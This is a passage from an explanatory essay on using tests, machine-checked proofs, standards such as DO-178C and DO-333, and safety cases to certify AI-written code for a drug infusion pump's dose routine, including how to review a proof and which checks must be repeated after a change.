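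The argument that AI reduces the effort of verification has held up well. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, while Google DeepMind's work on Signal took four weeks. The two aren't directly comparable, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel does and the Signal theorems cover selected security properties, but the difference is large enough that it would remain in a fairer comparison. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers it hard to deny that AI has made verification mainstream.

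Kleppmann was a little too confident when he described the proof checker as small, verified and virtually impossible to fool. Less than eight months later, Lean's kernel accepted a false proof of the Collatz conjecture. A manufacturer can still reduce the risk of accepting a false proof by using several checkers.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They were responding to another optimist, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. Cherny had asked Claude to formalise part of Anthropic's software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but they object that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Now that proofs are easy to produce, they argue, the hard part is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

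The company would benefit if manufacturers believed this, but the studies above support it. Kleppmann largely agrees. He expected the challenge to move to the specification, which he thought was much easier to write than a proof by hand. He and the company differ on how much work is left, which depends on the software.

Some properties need almost no specification work. "The program never crashes" means the same thing for an XML reader and a pump, so Anthropic and Theorem could apply it to 123 libraries. People can also formalise a published standard or protocol and compare it with the theorem. Easily produced proofs should become routine for such properties, and manufacturers will soon need a good reason not to prove that a new pump is free of memory errors.

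For the dose routine's contract, by contrast, no standard settles whether a pump should round 0.06 millilitres per hour down to zero, and a faster prover doesn't help decide it. But the decision is easier to check when proofs take little effort. An engineer can try dozens of planted errors and expected consequences in an afternoon, whereas investigating each failed proof might once have taken a specialist a day. If the manufacturer changes the routine, it can prove the new version before release instead of arguing that the change was too small to matter.

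### The order in which to read a machine-written proof

A reviewer should start by checking the theorem statement, because a proof of the wrong theorem doesn't establish the intended claim. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) from OpenAI's mathematics release didn't state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. These mismatches occurred in a field where the intended claim is usually written out in full.

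The same article describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers accept it, but nobody can explain why it works. The lack of an explanation is less troubling here because mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on how to state the hypothesis, and they can compare a short formal statement with it. A pump's reviewer has no such agreed statement and must also judge whether the specification is right.

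Suppose a supplier sends a proof of the following theorem about the dose routine:

```
for every dose, weight and concentration:
    if valid(dose, weight, concentration)
    and model(dose, weight, concentration) = (rate, alarm)
    then rate <= MAX_RATE
    and (if ideal(dose, weight, concentration) > MAX_RATE then alarm)

valid:  weight > 0 and concentration > 0 and dose * weight <= 65535
ideal:  dose * weight / concentration, in ordinary arithmetic
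model:  a Lean version of the pump's C code, written by a language model
```

The last two lines of the theorem, its conclusion, require the rate to stay within the cap and the alarm to sound when the ideal rate is too high. A pump that never delivers anything and always sounds its alarm meets both requirements, so the reviewer should send the theorem back and ask for one that requires the correct rate.

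Real theorems can contain similar gaps for good reasons. Zellic's theorem covers how every run ends once it reaches the program's main function, but it allows a run to crash or get stuck while glibc is starting up. Leip states this openly, and the gap is acceptable in a theorem about security. For a pump, the reviewer would need separate evidence that it starts.

The reviewer should next check the assumptions, including those inside definitions with reassuring names. Despite its name, `valid` excludes a zero concentration, one of the cases where the routine has to stop the pump. It also excludes a 70 kg adult on any dose above 93. The reviewer should open every definition that the theorem uses, confirm that ordinary patients satisfy the assumptions, and print the list of axioms. Software that generates the theorem can make this harder by spreading one assumption over several files, so the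 reviewer can reasonably ask the supplier for a version with all the definitions in one place.

Finally, the reviewer should check the link between the model and the pump. Here a language model wrote `model`, so the reviewer needs evidence that it matches the C code. A mechanical translation would be good evidence, and a comparison on millions of random inputs would be weaker. If the proof is about the compiled program, the reviewer should check that the compiled file it covers is identical to the one in the pump, and that the proof describes the pump's processor.

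The checker is worth running only after that. It should run on a computer that the agent can't access, and a second checker should check the proof too. The manufacturer should also record who approved the theorem and when. If somebody changed the theorem to fit a proof the agent had already found, the reviewer should treat the theorem as the agent's work and reread it from the beginning.

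## Combining tests and proofs into a safety case

Even if the pump manufacturer has good tests and a proof of the right theorem, the regulator still needs an argument that together they show the pump is safe enough for patients. A safety case uses a structured series of claims, with evidence for each, to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Some regulators ask for a safety case and let the developer choose the methods. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* contrasts this with certification by standards, where the developer follows guidelines that specify processes, documents, reviews and tests. The two approaches work together in practice, because following a standard produces much of the evidence a safety case needs.

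### What the standards ask for

Each industry has its own standard, and they all demand more evidence where a failure could do more harm:

- DO-178C covers airliner software. Developers must show that the finished program meets its requirements and, at level A, measure their tests to MC/DC. One supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, and a companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use.
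- IEC 61508 covers industrial safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a target failure rate and a list of recommended techniques.
- ISO 26262 covers cars, and IEC 62304 covers medical devices such as the pump.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that avionics projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. This expense is one reason the industry wanted permission to replace some tests with proofs.

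### Where a proof may replace a test

DO-333 allows a proof to replace tests that check code against its requirements. Airbus had already done this on parts of the critical software for the A380, A350 and A400M, with the certification authorities' agreement. An engineer writes a contract for each C function during detailed design. After the function is coded in a separate step, a proof tool checks the code against the contract. Airbus calls this unit proof because it replaces unit tests, which check one function at a time.

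Coverage measurements make no sense for a proof, so DO-333 has four substitutes. For the dose routine, they would work like this:

- Every requirement needs a complete proof, and somebody has to justify each assumption, such as the screen sending the weight in tenths of a kilogram.
- The contract must specify an output for every input. The dose routine's contract does, because its three cases don't overlap and leave nothing out.
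- The outputs must depend only on the inputs that the design allows. If the rate also depended on the display's brightness setting, this check would reveal it.
- Somebody must review the code for parts that no requirement calls for, including code that can never run.

The second check can't show that the requirements themselves are complete, as Moy and Ledinot acknowledge.

Developers must also show that what they proved about the source code remains true of the machine code. Brown, Delseny and colleagues call this property preservation in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, a paper on the draft that became DO-333. They expected tests to remain mandatory and to be the main way of verifying the machine code. *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an unofficial paper from a users' group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, confirms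 that using formal methods does not change the objectives for machine code. Airbus analyses the compiler's output and still tests how the parts work together, how long they take and how they behave on the hardware.

Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier. Daniels and Tudor report a similar saving from a blind trial on car software. Human review, a commercial analysis tool and a formal tool all found the same 48 planted errors, but the formal tool cut the time by 60% to 80% and also found one unplanted error. The trial is better evidence that proof saves time than that it finds more defects. An independent repeat would be useful, because Tudor works for the company that makes the formal tool.

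Other developers can now follow published examples. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to an aircraft's flight guidance system. According to Military Embedded Systems, there is also a detailed process for replacing some tests with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. Its developers have discussed the process with the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA.

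### How little connects a standard to a failure rate

Under IEC 61508, a protection system at level 3 should fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000, and one at level 4 on fewer than one in 10,000. A safety-case author would like to claim these limits for software because it follows the standard. But Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the standard gives no guidance on how much evidence justifies a given confidence in those figures.

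Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The standard's drafters declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as how fast developers find defects, because they had no confidence in the available methods.

The best evidence for DO-178C is the airliner safety record, which suggests that its process turns requirements into code well. The record doesn't show how much each activity contributes, because there is no comparison group of airliners whose software skipped MC/DC or independent review. It is also less reassuring about the requirements themselves. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its software followed its requirements and delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight.

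### Whether a language model has to be qualified

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its intended use. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that developers must qualify a tool under DO-330 if they rely on its output without fully verifying it. A language model would be very hard to qualify because it can produce different code from the same request.

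Moy and Ledinot say that developers rarely qualify a compiler because it takes so much work, so they check its output instead. Checking the output could also work for a language model.

EASA (2026) supports this reasoning in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, proposing that AI tools may not need qualification if people "fully and independently" verify their outputs. Otherwise, a tool whose output somebody relies on in a safety-related activity should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The proposal covers AI tools in general and doesn't mention code generators, but it applies naturally to them. Under a similar rule in ISO 26262, a tool needs no qualification if the rest of the process is very likely to catch its errors.

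More detailed rules are on the way. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes proposals for data-driven AI systems, which are a different problem from ordinary code written by an AI. EASA also invited comments on a new issue of its AI guidance until August 2026. For car and industrial software, ISO/IEC (2024) published a technical report, TR 5469, that covers using AI to develop safety functions. BSI says the planned successor, TS 22440, also covers using AI to verify them. According to workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, the TS 22440 draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard on AI, ED-324, was due by the end of 2026.

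EASA's paper doesn't bind medical regulators, so before a model writes any code, a pump manufacturer should agree with its own regulator on what counts as full and independent verification.

### What independent verification requires

At its higher levels, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do much of the verification, though a tool can do some of it. If one AI model writes the dose routine, its contract and its tests, the verification isn't independent. Using a second model only partly fixes this, so people should at least approve the contract and work out the expected test results.

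The standards also require traceability: records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the test or proof that checks it. A model can write these links in seconds, and some may be plausible but wrong. A reviewer can check a link by deleting the code it points to and rerunning the linked test. If the test still passes, either the link or the test is wrong.

The verification tools then matter more, because nobody will catch what they miss. NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies* notes that formal methods tools had rarely been qualified. Researchers therefore ran simulated qualifications of a model checker and an abstract interpreter between 2014 and 2016. A manufacturer that uses an unqualified verifier to check unqualified code still has to show that the verifier can be trusted.

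Coding rules are another part of the evidence. MISRA, which began in the car industry, publishes rules that ban risky features of C and C++. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five chatbots for code that followed the C++ rules completely. Each program had between 13 and 67 violations. The most common was an automatic conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, which can break the dose routine's multiplication in C. These were 2025 models with one attempt each, and ChatGPT corrected a violation when Umer pointed it out.

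In *Generation and Verification* (2026), model-written C for cars scored better on rule checkers than code that engineers had written and shipped. The paper attributes this to what the checkers measure, not to better code. A safety case still needs a clean report from a rule checker, but that report is weak evidence that a drug pump, for example, calculates the right dose.

### FORGE

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE to produce, for code written by a language model, the kind of evidence that safety standards recognise. The language model first writes a controller in a restricted form of Java. Rule-based programs then translate the Java into mathematical models for three verifiers. Dafny checks individual steps against contracts, FDR4 checks for states in which the controller gets stuck, and Isabelle proves properties of the controller's state. FORGE turns each failure into instructions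 for the language model, which tries again.

The method was tested with Claude Opus 4.8 on three controllers of 221 to 618 lines: a ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle, and a robot that looks for chemical leaks. With feedback from the verifiers, all 15 runs passed every verifier within three rounds. When the model received feedback only from the compiler and the translation steps, all 15 runs ended with code that at least one verifier rejected. Dafny was the only verifier to reject six of these programs, and Isabelle the only one to reject two. This is good evidence that feedback from verifiers helps and that using more than one is sensible.

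Wei and colleagues also report that none of 30 first attempts passed. This result is less informative than it sounds, because 20 of the failures involved errors that would have been caught before they could hurt anyone. All ten programs for the chemical robot failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot clashed with the reserved word "clock".

A more serious limit is that FORGE generates the Dafny contracts from the Java code, so the contracts can repeat the code's mistakes. FORGE does check that every requirement has some matching code, but the model itself links the requirements to the code, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't establish whether the code is correct.

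They also list what a certifier would still need, including qualified tools, independence, validated requirements and an argument that the translation preserves the Java code's meaning. They fairly describe FORGE's output as evidence for an engineer to review.

### A safety case for the dose routine

A safety case begins with the stated use. The original routine can't support any claim about newborns. Suppose the manufacturer limits the pump to adults and changes the routine so that it stops the flow and sounds the alarm if the calculated rate is below 1.0 millilitres per hour. At all other rates, rounding down withholds less than a tenth of the prescribed dose, which the clinicians accept for these drugs. As in an earlier example, the entry screen allows weights up to 300 kg, doses up to 1,000 and twenty concentrations.

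The main claim is that the risk of the pump giving an adult a dangerously wrong rate is acceptably low. It depends on six others:

1. The requirements are right for adult wards. The evidence is a list of hazards, a review by clinicians, and sample prescriptions whose rates a pharmacist worked out separately.
2. The source code meets its contract for every input. The evidence is a proof, a second checker, and a set of planted errors that the verifier rejected.
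3. The compiled routine gives the same answers on the pump's own processor. The screen allows about 60 million combinations of inputs, so a tester can run them all.
4. Nothing else can change the rate before it reaches the motor. The evidence is a verified kernel that isolates the routine, and a model check of how the keypad and motor software interact.
5. The motor delivers the right amount on time. The evidence comes from measuring the flow and the response times of finished pumps.
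6. Nurses enter the right values, or notice when they haven't. The evidence comes from trials with nurses on realistic wards.

The proof and the exhaustive test complement each other. The test covers the compiler and the processor, which the proof assumes work correctly, and the proof covers inputs that the screen should block but might not. If the two disagree on any of the 60 million cases, one of them rests on a false assumption.

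The weakest claims limit how confident the assessor can be in the argument. If the assessor has a 1% doubt about each of the six claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%. The test and the proof do not reduce the doubt about what nurses will type.

Bishop and colleagues examine a common way of handling such doubts. An engineer who is 99% confident that a component fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000 might decide that it is safe to treat one in 1,000 as certain. But the remaining 1% could all belong to a component that fails every time. If *y* is the claimed failure probability and *x* is the doubt about it, the worst case is a failure probability of

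*x* + *y* − *xy*

For the engineer's figures this is about one in 100, ten times higher than the "safe" number. Supporting one in 1,000 would take, for example, 99.95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 2,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that the method gives pessimistic results until the assessor can add a long record of failure-free operation. It is still a useful check on a safety case that treats high confidence as certainty.

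### Which methods catch which defects

The following table shows what tests and proofs can do about each class of defect in the pump, and what could remain after both:

| Defect | Tests that can catch it | Proofs and analyses that can catch it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as the 16-bit overflow | Boundary values, or every input | A proof that models machine arithmetic | Very little, if the contract is right |
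| Missing requirement, such as air in the line | Realistic trials, if air gets into the line during one | None, unless somebody adds the requirement | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Wrong unit | A test from the entry screen to the measured flow | A proof, if the contract has the right unit | A mistake that the testers share |
| Race, such as clearing the concentration mid-calculation | Stress tests, for some timings | A model check of every order of events | Events missing from the model |
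| Timing, such as a late alarm | Measurements on the finished pump | Calculation of the longest possible running time | Delays in parts outside the analysis |
| Compiler | Tests of the machine code on the pump's processor | A verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code | Untested inputs and unverified compiler stages |
| Hardware | Factory tests and deliberately introduced faults | A proof of the chip's design | Faults that develop during use |
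| Operator interaction, such as entering the wrong concentration | Trials with nurses | A model check for confusing sequences of screens | Plausible but wrong entries |

Combining tests and proofs works best for arithmetic, race conditions, timing and compilers, where somebody can state precisely what should happen. It works least well for missing requirements, hardware that wears out, and human error. In 2007, another A320 overran a runway at São Paulo. One thrust reverser was out of order, and the pilot moved only one of the two thrust levers into the reverse position. The requirements allowed either reverser to deploy only if both levers were at idle or in reverse. Daniels and Tudor list this among the accidents in which the software met its requirements. A proof would not have helped, but a simulator trial in which pilots landed with one reverser out of order might have.

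### Monitors and backup controllers

Manufacturers can limit the harm from some of the remaining defects with a run-time monitor, a small program or circuit that checks the running system's behaviour against simple rules. On the pump, a separate chip could calculate the rate from the nurse's entries, compare it with the flow sensor's reading, and stop the motor if the two disagreed for 30 seconds. If a memory fault left the motor running at 20 millilitres per hour, the patient would get about 0.17 millilitres before the monitor acted. The monitor doesn't have to identify the cause, so it can catch compiler errors, memory faults and worn motors.

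Stopping the pump isn't always safe, because a patient may depend on the drug to keep their blood pressure up. In that case, the pump needs a backup controller, a simpler program that takes over when the monitor finds a problem. It might keep the flow at the last rate a nurse confirmed and sound the alarm. The underwater vehicle in the FORGE study has a controller with a similar role, which overrides the operator's commands to avoid a collision.

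A backup can also reduce the reliability that a safety case must claim for complicated software. The original plan for Sizewell B required the software-based protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues report that experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the one in 1,000 figure based on evidence about the development process and the code, and licensed the reactor before statistical tests supported it.

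Aviation regulators disagree about how far to require such protection. According to Daniels and Tudor, EASA said at a meeting that it would not accept a good development process as the only defence against a shared defect that disables an aircraft's flight controls. The FAA took a different view, and Daniels and Tudor object that EASA never formally issued the document behind its position. EASA's caution is sensible when one mistake could disable every copy of the software at once, but the backup has to differ in more than who programmed it.

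Monitors have limits of their own:

- If the monitor reads the same faulty sensor or follows the same wrong requirement as the main software, it will agree with the mistake. A monitor that also expects doses per hour won't notice that the hospital prescribes them per minute.
- False alarms add up. If 500 pumps ran all year and each stopped needlessly once in 10,000 hours, nurses would deal with about 440 false stops a year, and some might start to ignore the alarm.
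- A monitor can contain defects. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), a paper on verifying monitors, cites bug reports about Copilot, a tool that generates monitors in C (not Microsoft's assistant). In one, the generated code accessed memory outside a buffer.
- A backup controller may sit unused for years, so nobody will notice that it has stopped working unless the hospital tests it regularly.

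A monitor is usually much simpler than the software it watches, so it is a good candidate for both a proof and an exhaustive test.

### After a modification

A safety case applies to one version of the pump. After a change, the manufacturer has to work out which requirements, contracts, source files and machine code differ from the approved version, and then decide what to do about each piece of evidence.

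A function with new code needs a new proof. The functions that call it need new proofs only if its contract changed, although rerunning every proof is safer and takes only computer time. Any part whose machine code, timing or hardware changed needs new tests on the pump. For the other parts, the manufacturer can argue that nothing relevant has changed, ideally by showing that the machine code and everything it depends on are the same.

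| Change | Prove again | Test again | Argue unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearer variable name | Nothing, if the machine code is identical | Nothing | The whole pump |
| A twenty-first concentration | Nothing, because the proof covers every concentration | The entry screen and 3 million new combinations | The dose routine |
| A maximum rate of 300 instead of 200 | The routine and everything that relies on the old maximum | Rates around 300, the alarm and the motor | The display's code |
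| A new processor | Any proof about machine code | Everything, including timing | The source-code proof, if it assumed the same number sizes |

Even if all the tests and proofs pass, clinicians still have to decide whether 30.0 millilitres per hour is a safe maximum and whether the new concentration is easy to confuse with an old one. New machine code also usually resets the count of failure-free demands to zero.

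Language models can now redo many of the proofs, but other steps still need people or real time. Suppose agents make 100 changes a day. If an engineer takes 15 minutes to check each argument that the rest of the pump is unaffected, the checks will take 25 hours of work a day. If each argument is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, there is nearly a 10% chance every day that at least one is wrong. A run of 4,603 simulated ten-minute infusions takes 32 days on one pump, so if the software changes daily, the run can't be completed on any one version before the next replaces it.

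The manufacturer can let agents edit freely during development and put only frozen releases through the full procedure. It can also keep the dose calculation, the maximum rate and the alarm in a small separate program, so that most edits, such as those to the display, leave the critical machine code unchanged.
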